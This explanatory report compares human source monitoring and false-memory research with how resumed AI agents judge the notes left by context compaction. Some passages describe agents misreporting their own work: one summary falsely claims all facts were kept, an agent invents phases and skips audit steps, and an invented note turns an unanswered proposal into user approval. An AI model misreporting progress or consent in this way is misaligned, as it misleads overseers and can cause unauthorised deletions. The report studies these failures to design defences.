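# Human source monitoring, cryptomnesia and memory aids as analogues for the notes AI agents inherit

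## What a resumed agent inherits and why human memory is the comparison

Source monitoring is the psychologists' term for how people judge where a memory, belief or idea came from. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing, and sometimes get it wrong. They may take a friend's idea for their own, or remember a claim but forget that it came from an advertisement. AI agents now face what looks like a similar problem. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads some text and either replies or calls a tool, such as a search or a file edit. The program adds the result to the text, and the model reads all of it again. On a long job, the text outgrows what the model can read, and the agent must continue from notes it doesn't remember writing.

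### How the context empties and what takes its place

The context window is the text a language model can read at one time. Text outside it has no effect on the model unless something brings it back in. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* illustrates a session of the coding agent Claude Code. The window in that session holds 200,000 tokens (fragments of text, usually shorter than a word), and the files the agent reads take up most of the space.

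Passages in the context window carry role labels that mark them as coming from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, builds its prompt from labelled items. The surrounding program attaches the labels, and nothing in a label shows whether it is correct.

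Compaction means replacing a long transcript with a shorter, model-written summary so that the agent can keep working. Anthropic's *Compaction* documents one version. When the input tokens pass a threshold, 150,000 by default, the company's server instructs the model that has been doing the work to summarize the transcript, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc." The server puts the summary in its own block, and the model continues from there. On later requests, the server drops every message before the block.

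Developers vary almost every part of this. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes ways to keep the most recent turns word for word or use a custom summarizer. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work across compactions, keeps the original task prompt, the agent's last action and the result of that action. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that people cannot read, sometimes alongside items kept from the old context window. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, every user message stayed verbatim, while the assistant's messages, the tool results and the reasoning went into the encrypted item.

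Some methods edit content out of an agent's history instead of summarizing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, part of the manual for its testing software Inspect, lists this among several strategies. Anthropic's *Context editing* covers a rule-based version that clears old tool results. This can leave an agent's remarks in place after the evidence for them is gone.

A session that simply ends may leave no summary. A new Claude Code session starts from the system prompt, instruction files, and a memory file that Anthropic describes as Claude's notes to itself from previous sessions. Only the first 200 lines or 25KB of the memory file load. The same files reload from disk after a compaction, but instructions tied to a particular folder don't reload until the agent next reads a file there.

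With some memory stores, the model sees the notes only if it looks them up, and it may never do so. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) gave a coding agent a store with four notes relevant to its task, working tools for consulting the store and guidance on using them. The agent made no memory call in 114 turns. That was a single run, but in five other runs that began without any notes about the task, the agents wrote at most one memory each.

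A resumed agent is one that continues a task after a compaction or in a new session, with notes instead of the full transcript. Its inherited notes are any text from earlier work that it reads as a record of that work, such as a summary, memory file or handoff note.

### What goes missing

By Anthropic's account, compaction removes full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. The agent can still refer to the work but no longer has the exact code it read. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains why a good summarizer can't fully solve this. The summary is final before the next request arrives, so the summarizer has to predict what later steps will need. Each later compaction works on the output of an earlier one and can only discard more.

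Saha ran a deliberately harsh test. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten invented operational facts, such as a rollback deadline, once in a file that the test program then deleted. The model then audited source files through 108 forced compactions. The first summary contained none of the ten facts, and neither did 105 of the others. The two exceptions came right after one of the agent's own searches accidentally turned up the facts again.

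A summary "can only discard" information about the original transcript, but new statements can still appear in it. In a second run, Saha's software re-supplied the ten facts after every compaction, and they reached the final report intact, but nothing protected the agent's record of its progress. The agent skipped two phases of a sixteen-phase audit of 64 files, invented a numbering scheme that reached "Phase 52", and audited finished files again. The false scheme was carried forward in the summaries. In a pilot, one summary included the statement that all ten facts had been kept, but it contained none of them.

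These are single runs with a small model, by a developer testing his own memory software. Ordinary compaction does less damage. All twelve of Saha's runs on a real programming task went through at least one compaction and passed their tests. The damage seems to come from repeated compaction, and from losing details that don't matter to the job until much later.

Helwig (2026), in *Memory as Infrastructure*, reports on a less artificial case, eight months of work by Claude Code on one codebase, with 90 session boundaries in the last two months. He writes that after compaction "the plan survives, the *why* does not". He also reports a failure that loss can't explain. Three sessions in a row proposed building a subsystem that already existed, even though the design documents were in context each time. This is one project without a control group, and Helwig is describing a system that he and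 the agent built. Still, it is a reason not to blame every error of a resumed agent on missing text.

### Three questions about a five-line note

Suppose an agent is clearing out the old software behind an online shop. Its context fills up, and the resumed agent finds this handoff note (an invented one):

1. Ran the checkout tests; all 48 passed.
2. User approved deleting the old orders table.
3. The report-mailer service is unused.
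4. Connection timeout should be 30 seconds.
5. Backup already done, skip the backup step.

The lines look equally reliable, but they have very different histories, which the resumed agent can't see. The agent did run the tests, but it had only proposed the deletion, and the user had not answered. After a quick search of the code, it had said the mailer service was "probably" unused. It copied the timeout from a web page without attribution. Someone else with access to the file wrote line 5.

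One can ask of any note who wrote it, what it was based on, and whether it still holds.

| Line | Who wrote it | What it was based on | Whether it still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent | Test output that it read | Only if the code hasn't changed since |
| 2 | The agent | Its own proposal | It never held |
| 3 | The agent | A quick search, with a "probably" | Open, and it was open from the start |
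| 4 | The agent | An unnamed web page | Depends on the page and on the software version |
| 5 | Someone else | Unknown | Unknown until somebody looks for the backup |

Answering one question doesn't settle the others. The agent wrote four of the five lines, and one of those four is false. Line 1 has the best source of the five, but it could be out of date within the hour.

Developers have started to work on these questions, usually one at a time. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies unsupported policy in agents' handoff summaries. It includes a summarizing prompt with a heading for approvals, where the model must put "what was requested and the exact answer received, or 'none'". An agent that filled in that heading honestly could not have written line 2. *FOCUS* (2026), a paper on agents that locate faulty code, has a compaction prompt that tells the model to preserve the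 original degree of confidence and keep hypotheses separate from code it has observed. Following that prompt would fix line 3. Both prompts are meant to preserve the basis of a note, which has to happen before the reset, while the evidence is still in the context window.

Afterwards the resumed agent has to check the world or some surviving record. It can rerun the tests or look for the backup. If every user message has survived verbatim, it can check line 2 against what the user typed. For the third question, Helwig's project has a standing rule that the agent uses facts it has derived in the current session without deriving them again, but verifies claims from documents and memory before acting on them. Saha's software marks each note with a caution that an AI session recorded it and no human endorsed it, and adds a warning if the file in question has since changed. These labels help with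 authorship and staleness, but they wouldn't reveal that the 30 seconds came from a web page.

### What "self-written" can mean

For a person, "I wrote this" has one ordinary meaning. For an agent it has at least three.

- **Same model.** The model that wrote the note is the model now reading it. This could be true of a note from a stranger's session on an unrelated job.
- **Same task thread.** The note comes from an earlier stretch of the same piece of work, even if the developer has changed models in between.
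- **Same uninterrupted run.** The text is still in the window in which the model produced it. No inherited note passes this test, since a reset always lies between the writing and the reading.

From here on, "self-written" means written earlier in the same task thread, which is the nearest thing to a diarist's relation to a diary. By this definition, lines 1 to 4 are self-written and line 5 is not. This report uses "same-model" where an experiment establishes only that the same model wrote a text.

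What a developer tells the model about authorship is separate from all three senses. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* presents the summary as "written by you before a context reset". The Codex CLI prompts reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always attribute the summary to "another language model", whichever model wrote it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), on constraints that summaries drop, reproduces two prompts. Anthropic's addresses the summarizing model as the author of the transcript, while the other has it summarize a conversation between a user and "an AI coding assistant". In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), one agent takes over another's unfinished task, so the message about "a previous agent" is accurate.

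Role labels vary in the same way. Anthropic's summary comes back under the assistant label, while *RECAP* inserts the summary as a new user message. *RECAP*'s choice seems risky for line 2, because a false report of the user's consent would appear under the label that normally marks the user's own words.

### Likeness of behaviour and likeness of cause

An agent can resemble a forgetful person in its behavior alone, or in both its behavior and the cause. Either one might drop the "probably" that is missing from line 3, and the two errors would look identical from the outside. A person might drop it because the memory of a hasty search has faded while the memory of its result hasn't. The resumed agent drops it because the word isn't in its notes.

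A person and a resumed agent can make similar errors about where a remark came from, but the errors differ in what would make them worse. A month's delay might worsen the person's error, but delay alone doesn't affect the agent, because a note gives the model the same input after a year as after a second. The number of times the remark has been compacted might matter a great deal for the agent, as might the wording of the summarizing prompt. Similar behaviour can therefore suggest which errors to look for, but a human finding can predict what an agent will do in untested conditions only if the errors share a cause.

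Human and agent errors probably share some causes, and the best candidates are flaws in the record itself. If a man who can't remember last week reads "the service is unused" in his own notebook, he can't tell that he left out the word "probably", and an agent reading its own notes has the same problem. Other human errors depend on the reader's mental processes. According to the source-monitoring framework, psychology's main account of these errors, people infer where a memory came from using qualities such as its vividness. Experiments on models are needed to find out whether anything in them plays the same role.

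Saha describes each session of a coding agent as "a competent worker with total amnesia who can read the wiki". The nearest medical condition is anterograde amnesia, severe difficulty in forming new lasting memories after an illness or injury. The comparison is partly accurate. A resumed agent reasons and reads as well as it did before the reset, and many patients with anterograde amnesia also keep these abilities. Both need records to continue a project from one day to the next.

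A patient loses new memories continually, though, whereas the agent has every word in its window until the reset and then loses most of them at once. A larger difference is in how each can tell who wrote a note. A patient who opens an old diary can go by the handwriting and by whether the entries feel familiar. That feeling can mislead, as it may have misled Clive Wearing, a musician with profound amnesia who disowned entries in his own diary, but it is still some evidence. Nobody has shown that a language model has a comparable feeling of familiarity. It may respond differently to its own phrasing than to a stranger's, which experiments can test. Otherwise it has only the note's wording, the role label and the developer's introduction to go on, and plain text has no handwriting to show whether someone else wrote line 5.

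## How people work out where a memory came from

Human memories, like the notes AI agents inherit, have no built-in mark of their source. Someone who remembers a conversation has to work out from what the memory contains whether it was a real conversation, a dream or a scene from a film. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard account of how people do this, the source-monitoring framework. It grew out of work by Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye, who in 1981 described reality monitoring, the part of source monitoring that separates what people perceived or were told from what they produced themselves.

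### Clues inside a memory

Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* lists many features of an event, such as objects, places, people, colors, tastes, emotions and whatever one was thinking at the time. People store some of these features and later recall a few or many of them. They compare what they recall with what they expect a perception, a dream or a thought to be like.

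Johnson and Mitchell give the example of a person who can't decide whether she took her medicine or only thought about taking it. Several kinds of detail could help her. She might remember perceptual detail, such as the feel of the bottle, or contextual detail, such as standing at the sink just before the phone rang. She might remember an emotion, such as relief at not having forgotten. Semantic detail, meaning what she knows about the matter, might include the fact that she usually takes the pill after breakfast. She may also remember mental work, such as the effort of reminding herself. If she remembers only the reminding, she should probably count the pills, because she may not have taken one.

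Traces of mental work matter most for telling one's own thoughts from outside events. Johnson and Mitchell say that memories of imagined events typically have less vivid detail of sight, time and place than memories of perceived events, and more detail about the deliberate activity of imagining. Imagining that takes little effort should therefore be harder to tell from seeing, because it leaves less of a trace, and this seems to be right. People who mentally complete half of a symmetrical shape later have trouble remembering whether they saw the half or the whole, but only if the shape's orientation made it easy to complete.

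None of these clues is decisive. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, and people can give convincing details of things that were never there. Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the unreal*, repeat the case of a witness who described a nonexistent tape recorder as "small, black, in a case, with no visible antenna". Cases like this persuaded some researchers that real and suggested memories are much alike. The disagreement over this is partly about whether to compare averages or single cases. On average, people rate their false memories as having less perceptual detail than their true ones, but this average difference isn't enough to determine whether a particular memory is true.

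Many errors come from ordinary comprehension. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" may later remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it while listening. After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher, people often remember hearing that he broke it. In both cases the person adds something sensible and later remembers it as part of what they heard.

Johnson and Mitchell stress that the same mechanisms produce both accurate and inaccurate source judgments. This makes the errors hard to eliminate. Someone who stopped trusting vivid memories would mistake fewer dreams for real events, but would also start to doubt events that really happened.

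### Quick judgments and slow ones

People make most source judgments quickly and without deliberation. If a memory has a lot of visual detail, for example, they assume they saw the event. Johnson and Mitchell call these judgments heuristic, and contrast them with systematic ones, which are slower and involve looking for more information and reasoning about it. In their example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. The memory is still vivid, but the person now has a reason to reject it.

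People tend to make the extra effort when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more errors when they have little time, are distracted, or accept weak evidence. Other errors start during the event, when distraction can leave useful details poorly connected to the rest of the memory, and being careful later can't connect them. Brain research fits this division fairly well. The hippocampus is central to binding the features of an event together, while damage to frontal regions can produce delusions and confabulations (false memories that the patient sincerely reports).

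People also recognize something they have met before (item memory) more easily than they remember where they met it (source memory). In *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) review experiments that made people answer after varying amounts of time. People could tell old items from new ones before they could tell the sources apart. Later analysts doubted that the first data were conclusive, but a stricter version of the experiment produced the same order.

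In an experiment by Tanyas and colleagues, some participants judged the source of each word right after recognizing it. The others finished the recognition test for all the words first, without knowing that a source test would follow. If people start working out the source while they are still deciding whether a word is old, the first group should have been slower to gather evidence about whether it was old, but the two groups did not differ significantly. This null result can't settle the question, but it fits the common experience of being sure you have heard something without knowing who said it.

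### Three kinds of mix-up

The framework distinguishes three kinds of source judgment:

- **External:** telling two outside sources apart, such as which of two friends recommended a restaurant.
- **Internal:** telling two products of one's own mind apart, such as whether one made a remark aloud or only thought of it.
- **Reality monitoring:** telling what came from outside from what one produced oneself.

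The false or doubtful lines of the handoff note in the previous section can be sorted the same way. Line 2 records the agent's own proposal as the user's approval, which looks like a failure of reality monitoring. Line 3 records the agent's own hunch as its own finding. Line 4 no longer gives its external source.

Reality monitoring may be the easiest of these judgments for people, or at least easier than telling two external sources apart. In *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, Raye and Johnson (1980) had two college students in each small group take turns saying single words while the others listened. Later, the speakers had to tell their own words from their partner's, and the listeners had to tell the two speakers' words apart. The speakers did better, both when they could choose their words fairly freely and when specific cues limited the choice.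 Raye and Johnson's explanation is that producing a word leaves a different kind of memory from hearing one. But speakers may also pay more attention than listeners, so the result alone doesn't prove this explanation.

Experimenters can also vary how people produce the words. In *Monitoring what is real*, participants were given pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", either in full or with only the first letter of the second word, which they had to complete. Some participants said the pairs aloud and others said them silently, and the given words were sometimes written and sometimes spoken. Later they saw the first word again and had to say whether they had perceived the second, imagined it, or never met it. Changing between written and spoken words alters the perceptual detail, while changing how participants produce them alters the traces of their own activity, so the design separates the two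 kinds of clue that the framework relies on. Researchers have since given comparable tests to language models, which the next section covers.

### People remember their own contributions better

People remember what they produced better than what somebody gave them. Psychologists call this the generation effect, and solving an anagram or finishing an incomplete word is enough to cause it. According to *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning*, the effect appears in both recognition and recall, and it grows with the delay before the test. The cause is less clear. A meta-analysis that the paper cites found that the effect did not depend on how difficult the task was, which counts against the obvious explanation that producing something takes more effort.

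*Misattributing the Source of Self-Generated Representations Related to Dissociative and Psychotic Symptoms* reports typical results from a task in which participants generated some items and the experimenter provided others. At test, participants recognized 88% of their own items and 65% of the experimenter's. They also correctly identified 96% of new items as new, so the difference doesn't come from saying "old" to everything. When asked who had produced an item, they were right for 82% of their own items and 84% of the experimenter's. Participants therefore remembered their own items much better, but were apparently no better at identifying who had produced them.

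Generating something can even make other source memories worse. Jurica and Shimamura (1999), in *Monitoring item and source information*, simulated a social conversation with three faces on a computer screen. Participants either answered a question from one of the faces or read a statement from it. Answering improved their memory for the items but harmed their memory for the sources. This need not contradict Raye and Johnson, because the procedure never tested participants on the items they had generated, as Geghman and Multhaup (2004) point out in *How generation affects source memory*. The result therefore concerns memory for who was speaking to the participants. Someone busy composing an answer might well forget who asked the question and still know that the answer was their own.

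### "It had to be you"

People seem to know about the generation effect, or at least act as if they do. Johnson and Raye observed in 1981 that most people think they will remember what they produced better than what came from elsewhere. This expectation affects how people guess. Dodson and Schacter (2001), in *If I had said it I would have remembered it*, describe an experiment by Foley, Johnson and Raye in which participants heard some words and said others aloud. When participants mistook new words on a later test for old ones, they tended to say they had heard them rather than said them.

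When people attribute a new word to somebody else, they must be guessing, because the word has no source in the experiment for them to remember. They seem to reason that the word is familiar but they don't remember saying it, as they would if they had, so somebody else must have said it. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" bias.

Dodson and Schacter tested the same expectation in a different way. They showed 42 Harvard students 16 lists of 15 related words, of a kind that produces false memories. A list might include "tired" and "dream" but leave out the obvious "sleep". One group said each word aloud as it appeared, and the other heard it through headphones. If people expect to remember what they said, the speakers should have a reason to reject "sleep" that the listeners lack.

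| Words that students called old | Heard | Said aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Studied words, separate groups | 71% | 76% |
| Related words not studied, separate groups | 72% | 51% |
| Studied words, each student doing both | 70% | 79% |
| Related words not studied, each student doing both | 57% | 58% |

The listeners accepted the missing words as often as the real ones, while the speakers accepted far fewer missing words. But the speakers might just have remembered each list better and noticed that "sleep" wasn't on it. So in a second experiment, 27 students each said half the lists and heard the other half. If better memory were the explanation, they should still have accepted fewer of the words missing from the lists they said. Expecting to remember saying a word couldn't help them, because a student who didn't remember saying "sleep" might have heard it. The advantage for spoken lists disappeared,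 which supports Dodson and Schacter's account.

When people don't recognize an item, it is sensible for them to guess "not me". The recognition rates above mean that participants failed to recognize 12% of their own items and 35% of the experimenter's. With equal numbers of each, someone who attributed every unrecognized item to the experimenter would be right about three times in four. This works because people usually remember what they produced, so not remembering an item is evidence that someone else produced it.

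### Separating memory from guesswork

If people guess in a biased way, the percentage of correct answers doesn't measure how well they remember sources. Riefer, Hu and Batchelder (1994) showed in *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring* that this problem affected research on the generation effect, and they proposed a statistical model to deal with it. Researchers now commonly use the two-high-threshold version, which Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published in 1996. Heck, Arnold and Arnold (2017) explain how it works in *TreeBUGS*.

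A participant studies items from two sources, A and B. In the test, these are mixed with new items, and the participant answers "A", "B" or "new" to each. The model treats an answer as the end of a path through a branching tree, and each branch has a probability:

- **D** is the probability that the participant recognizes an old item as old.
- **d** is the probability that, having recognized it, the participant also remembers its source.
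- **a** is the probability of guessing "A" for an item that the participant recognizes but whose source they don't remember.
- **b** is the probability of guessing that an unrecognized item is old.
- **g** is the probability of guessing "A" after guessing that an unrecognized item is old.

Three paths lead from an item of source A to the answer "A". The participant may recognize the item and remember its source, may recognize it and guess the source correctly, or may fail to recognize it and guess correctly twice. One multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the paths:

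P("A" | item from A) = D·d + D(1 − d)·a + (1 − D)·b·g

For an item from source B, remembering the source leads to the answer "B", so only the two guessing paths end in "A":

P("A" | item from B) = D(1 − d)·a + (1 − D)·b·g

The full model allows D and d to differ between the two sources and has another D for detecting that a new item is new. It has eight parameters, but the data supply only six independent numbers, so researchers have to assume that some of the parameters are equal. The formulas here use the same D and d for both sources. Subtracting the second formula from the first then leaves D·d, because guessing adds the same amount to both rates and any difference between them comes from memory.

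Suppose A means "self" and a woman recognizes every item (D = 1). She remembers the source of 60% of them (d = 0.6), and when she doesn't remember, she guesses "self" 30% of the time (a = 0.3). She then calls 72% of her own items her own (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72), along with 12% of other people's items (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12).

Under ordinary scoring, she is right about 72% of her own items and 88% of other people's. She remembers other people's contributions no better than her own, since d is 0.6 for both. The whole gap comes from her reluctance to guess "self".

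If d falls to 0, she calls 30% of items hers whether or not they are, so her answers reflect only bias. She would still score 70% on a test that contained only other people's items.

The same arithmetic changes how we can interpret the generation study, whose participants were right about 82% of their own items and 84% of the experimenter's. If we treat these as scores on recognized items only, and assume that participants who didn't remember the source guessed "self" half the time, d is 0.64 for their own items and 0.68 for the experimenter's. If they instead guessed "self" only 30% of the time, as the "it had to be you" bias might lead them to, d is 0.74 for their own items and 0.47 for the experimenter's. So we can't tell from the two nearly equal scores whether people remembered the source of their own items better. That requires an estimate of the guessing, which the new items help to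 provide, since anyone who attributes a new item to a source is guessing.

People also guess where a memory came from using what they know about the possible sources. *Executive Resources and Item-Context Binding* describes an experiment by Bayen, Nakamura, Dupuis and Yang in which two faces, named Tom and Jim, presented statements. Some statements sounded like a doctor, some like a lawyer, and some like neither. When participants didn't remember who had made a statement, they tended to choose the person they would have expected to make it. Heck and colleagues reanalyze a similar experiment with 84 participants, in which the doctor and the lawyer each presented balanced numbers of typical and untypical statements, so guessing by profession was no more accurate than chance. Outside the laboratory, doctors do talk more about medicine, so the same guess would often be correct.

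The model simplifies memory for a source by treating it as all or nothing, whereas signal-detection models, its main rivals, treat it as a matter of degree. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* compared one model of each type in five experiments that manipulated people's biases, and concluded that both were at least equally valid as measures of bias. Two sources can also be too few, so *Emotional valence boosts partial and specific source memory* uses an extended version with three categories of source and three sources in each, which allows for a person who remembers the kind of source but not which one it was.

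### The model applied to a resumed agent

The psychologists built this model for people, and none of the experiments above involved an AI agent. The argument that it also applies to a resumed agent is the author's own.

As in the previous section, "self" means an earlier stretch of the same task thread. When the agent judges a note, the whole note is in its context window. The agent doesn't need to recognize it from memory, so D is 1, and b and g drop out of the formulas. (This doesn't cover notes in a store that the agent never opens, because it makes no judgment about them.) The remaining parameters are d, the share of notes whose source the agent can determine, and a, its tendency to say "mine" about the rest.

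A person's d comes largely from details stored with the item, including traces of having produced it. The reset leaves the agent with no traces of having written the note, so its d has to come from cues in the text or attached to it. A cue can only help if it differs between the agent's own notes and other people's.

Role labels meet this condition when the surrounding program gives different authors different labels, but not when it loads a shared memory file as a single block, because all five lines of the invented note would then have the same label. A date earlier than the start of this thread shows that the agent didn't write the note in this thread. Style might help if the model can recognize its own phrasing, which experimenters have tested, but it won't distinguish notes written in this thread from notes written in a stranger's session with the same model.

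Plausibility is the weakest cue. An agent might well leave itself the line "Backup already done, skip the backup step", but in the invented case someone else wrote it. Strictly speaking, judging by plausibility is guessing in the psychologists' model. It helps the agent tell notes apart only where its own notes and other people's differ in content, as doctors' and lawyers' statements do outside the laboratory.

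If the developer tells the agent "you wrote these notes before a context reset", the statement applies equally to every note, so it should change a but not d. A blanket warning to be suspicious should also change a but not d. The values below are invented, but the percentages follow from the formulas.

| Situation | d | a | Own notes called own | Others' notes called own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some useful cues | 0.6 | 0.3 | 72% | 12% |
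| The same cues, plus "you wrote these" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 96% | 36% |
| The same cues, plus a warning | 0.6 | 0.1 | 64% | 4% |
| No useful cues | 0 | 0.3 | 30% | 30% |
| No useful cues, plus "you wrote these" | 0 | 0.9 | 90% | 90% |
| A reliable signature on each note | 0.95 | 0.3 | 96.5% | 1.5% |

The second and fifth rows show why a test that uses only self-written notes would be misleading. An agent with some real ability to recognise its own notes may score 96% on it, but an agent with none may still score 90%. A tester has to mix in notes by other authors to tell the two apart. With the five-line note, an agent that claims to have written every line is right about four of the five, but its one mistake is the line that tells it to skip the backup.

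The "it had to be you" inference also fails for a resumed agent. A person can reason that she would remember a note if she had written it, because writing usually leaves her with a memory. A resumed agent doesn't remember writing any of its notes, including those it did write, so the missing memory isn't evidence that someone else wrote a particular note. An agent could still reason as a person would, because it has read a great deal of text by people for whom the inference was valid. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents do this.

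### Whether a label can do better than a memory

This comparison may undersell the agent. The framework starts from the observation that human memories have no tags, but software can attach tags to anything. A log that records the author and time of each entry is a better guide than a vague sense of having been at the sink. With good records, an agent could easily beat a person at telling its own notes from others', as in the last row of the table.

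Agents are not necessarily bad at source monitoring. The argument is only that their accuracy depends on the record and the software around it rather than on anything they retained. The same agent could be nearly perfect on one system and no better than chance on another. A person's accuracy also varies, with distraction and with how similar the sources are, but she keeps most of her evidence when she moves to a new workplace.

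The errors should also be distributed differently. A woman who confuses some of her ideas with a colleague's will usually get others right, since each memory has its own details. A program that attaches the wrong label may attach it to every note it handles. An agent that trusts the label will then be wrong about all of them, with no vague memory of its own to make it hesitate. Human memory offers only limited protection here, as the witness with the tape recorder shows, but planting a false memory in a person is normally harder than adding a false note to a file you have write access to.

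Agents are probably better suited to slow, systematic judgments than to quick ones. According to Johnson and colleagues, source monitoring is based on qualities of experience, and nobody has shown that a language model has these. Working out that Frank was out of town takes only information and reasoning. An agent can similarly look up who last edited the file or whether the backup exists, if its tools allow it and something prompts it to look. People tend to check when a mistake would have serious consequences. A developer can give an agent the same policy in a standing instruction, such as to verify any note that would justify deleting data. Unlike a general warning, this could raise d, because the agent would gather evidence about the particular note.

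Better labels would not solve the whole problem, because compaction replaces many separately labeled passages with one summary that has a single label. That label may correctly identify who wrote the summary without showing where any of its claims came from.

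## Mistaking one's own output for something given or observed

People sometimes remember something they imagined or inferred as something they saw or heard. In this kind of reality-monitoring failure, material from a person's own mind seems to have come from outside. The error in line 2 of the handoff note, which records the agent's proposal as the user's approval, has the same form.

### Words that were never on the list

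Psychologists can produce this error in people using only a list of words. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, revived a procedure that Deese had published in 1959 and other researchers had largely ignored. They read lists of 12 words aloud to 36 students at Rice University. As in Dodson and Schacter's later experiment, each list left out a word that the others suggested. For example, one list included "table", "sit" and "legs" but not "chair". After each list, the students wrote down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess.

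The students recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the missing word after 40% of the lists, but other wrong words after only 14%, so they weren't guessing wildly. On a recognition test a few minutes later, they accepted as heard 84% of the missing words, 86% of the real ones and 2% of unrelated ones. They were sure they had heard 58% of the missing words.

In a second experiment, with 30 students and longer lists, recall of the missing word rose to 55%, compared with 47% for real words from the middle of a list. This time, when students recognized a word, they also had to answer "remember" if they could relive hearing it, perhaps with something about the speaker's voice, or "know" if they were only sure it had been there. After half of the lists they wrote down the words they remembered, and after the other half they did arithmetic. Of the missing words they later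 accepted, they claimed to remember 53% if they had done arithmetic after the list and 72% if they had recalled it. Recalling the lists also raised their acceptance of missing words from 72% to 81%. Apparently, recall strengthened the false memories along with the true ones.

Roediger and McDermott suggest that a student who hears "bed", "rest" and "tired" may think of "sleep" and later mistake the thought for a word on the tape. That would be a failure of reality monitoring, and the many "remember" answers support this explanation. But the word might also become easier to retrieve without the student consciously thinking of it. Association matters in both explanations, and Deese found a correlation of .87 between how often people made the error on a list and how readily the list's words made other people think of the missing word.

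Patients who confabulate make a similar error with whole events. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) reports that researchers have linked failures of reality monitoring to confabulation, and to hallucinations and delusions in schizophrenia. These links don't establish that the failures cause the symptoms. The paper's main purpose is to give language models a version of the human test.

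### Word pairs for six language models

Ranjan and colleagues tested six open models: four versions of Gemma 3 (two with 12 billion parameters and two with 27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), and the larger Llama 4. The word pairs came from Deese-style false-memory lists. In half of the trials, the model received both words and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received only the first and had to produce a second itself. It also rated how related the two words were, labeled the second word external or internal, and gave its confidence on a scale from 1 to 6.

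In the first experiment, the models judged each word's source in the same reply or a few turns later. All six identified 100% of their own words, which was easy because those words were only a few lines back. Some also called supplied words their own. In the version with several turns, the smallest Gemma correctly identified only 48% of the supplied words, so its perfect score on its own words came partly from answering "internal" too readily.

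Some of these errors began before the source question, when the models failed to copy the supplied word and wrote a different one. The paper calls this a reading hallucination. If a model receives "dream" and writes "night", it is no longer clear where the second word came from, but the scoring still counts only "external" as correct. These copying failures were the strongest predictor of a wrong source judgment in the first experiment. When the models copied correctly, their predicted accuracy was above 90%.

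The smallest Gemma was an exception to that average, and its results show that copying and source judgment can fail separately. When it did everything in one reply, it miscopied 63% of the supplied words but attributed all of its correct copies to the outside source. When the steps were spread over several turns, it miscopied only 10% but attributed just 54% of its correct copies to the outside source.

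An agent can correctly remember who supplied a detail and still get the detail wrong. Suppose a user asks for a 45-second timeout and the agent writes down 30. If the agent later reports that the user chose 30 seconds, it would be right about the source but wrong about the content. Human experiments have nothing comparable, because the experimenter controls what a participant sees.

The second experiment added a delay. The model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before it had to say where the second word in each pair came from. Nothing fades between a model's messages, so the delay only meant more text in between. Ranjan and colleagues ran each combination of model, list length and feedback 200 times. The table gives averages over all six models, and the errors on supplied words were calculated from the accuracy on those words.

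| Condition | Own words called own | Supplied words called own | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 23.7% | 14.8 points |
| Feedback after each answer | 56.7% | 43.5% | 13.2 points |

Without feedback, the models were right about 76% of supplied words and 38% of their own. Ranjan and colleagues take this as support for the source-monitoring framework. In their view, supplied words carry more perceptual and contextual detail, which helps once the models can no longer rely on the previous few lines.

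A bias toward answering "external" could produce these numbers. A model that called every word external would score 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own without telling them apart at all. One of the larger Gemmas came close, calling all of its own words external in 376 of its 400 runs without feedback. Most models scored near zero on the paper's signal-detection measure without feedback, which means they could barely tell the two kinds of words apart. The exception was Llama 3.3, which scored about 2 on the shorter lists. An unbiased judge with that score would be right about 84% of the time. Llama 3.3 probably accounts for most of the 14.8 points in the table.

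People given closely related word pairs also tend to mistake imagined words for perceived ones. The "it had to be you" bias might explain this in people, who expect to remember what they produced. It is hard to say whether the models had learned the same tendency or just favored one of the two answers.

One finding counts against a shared cause in people and models. Closer association between words creates more false memories in people, because the related word comes to mind so easily. In the models, closer association slightly reduced copying failures in the first experiment and had at most a negligible effect on the accuracy of their source judgments after the delay.

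### What feedback and confidence were worth

In half the runs of the second experiment, Ranjan and colleagues gave the models feedback throughout. During the first phase they told the model whether it had copied the word correctly or produced a new one, and during the test whether its source judgment was right. On average, this removed the models' preference for "external" without improving their discrimination. Assuming that the models recognized every word, the formulas from the previous section applied to the averages give a change in d from 0.15 to 0.13, and in a, the rate of guessing "mine", from 0.28 to 0.50. Ranjan and colleagues think feedback did more than shift a response criterion. That may be true of some models, but the averages don't show it.

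Individual models reacted very differently. Llama 3.3 improved slightly on the shorter lists, from 2.01 to 2.28. The smallest Gemma fell to −0.95, so it was systematically giving the wrong answer. To be wrong so consistently, it must still have had some information about the source but used it backwards. Feedback also almost quadrupled the odds of a copying failure, and the effect was greater with longer lists.

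Confidence was little help in finding the errors. In the first experiment the models were more confident when they were right, but after the delay their average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. That figure combines two small opposite effects, since confidence was slightly higher for right answers without feedback and for wrong answers with it.

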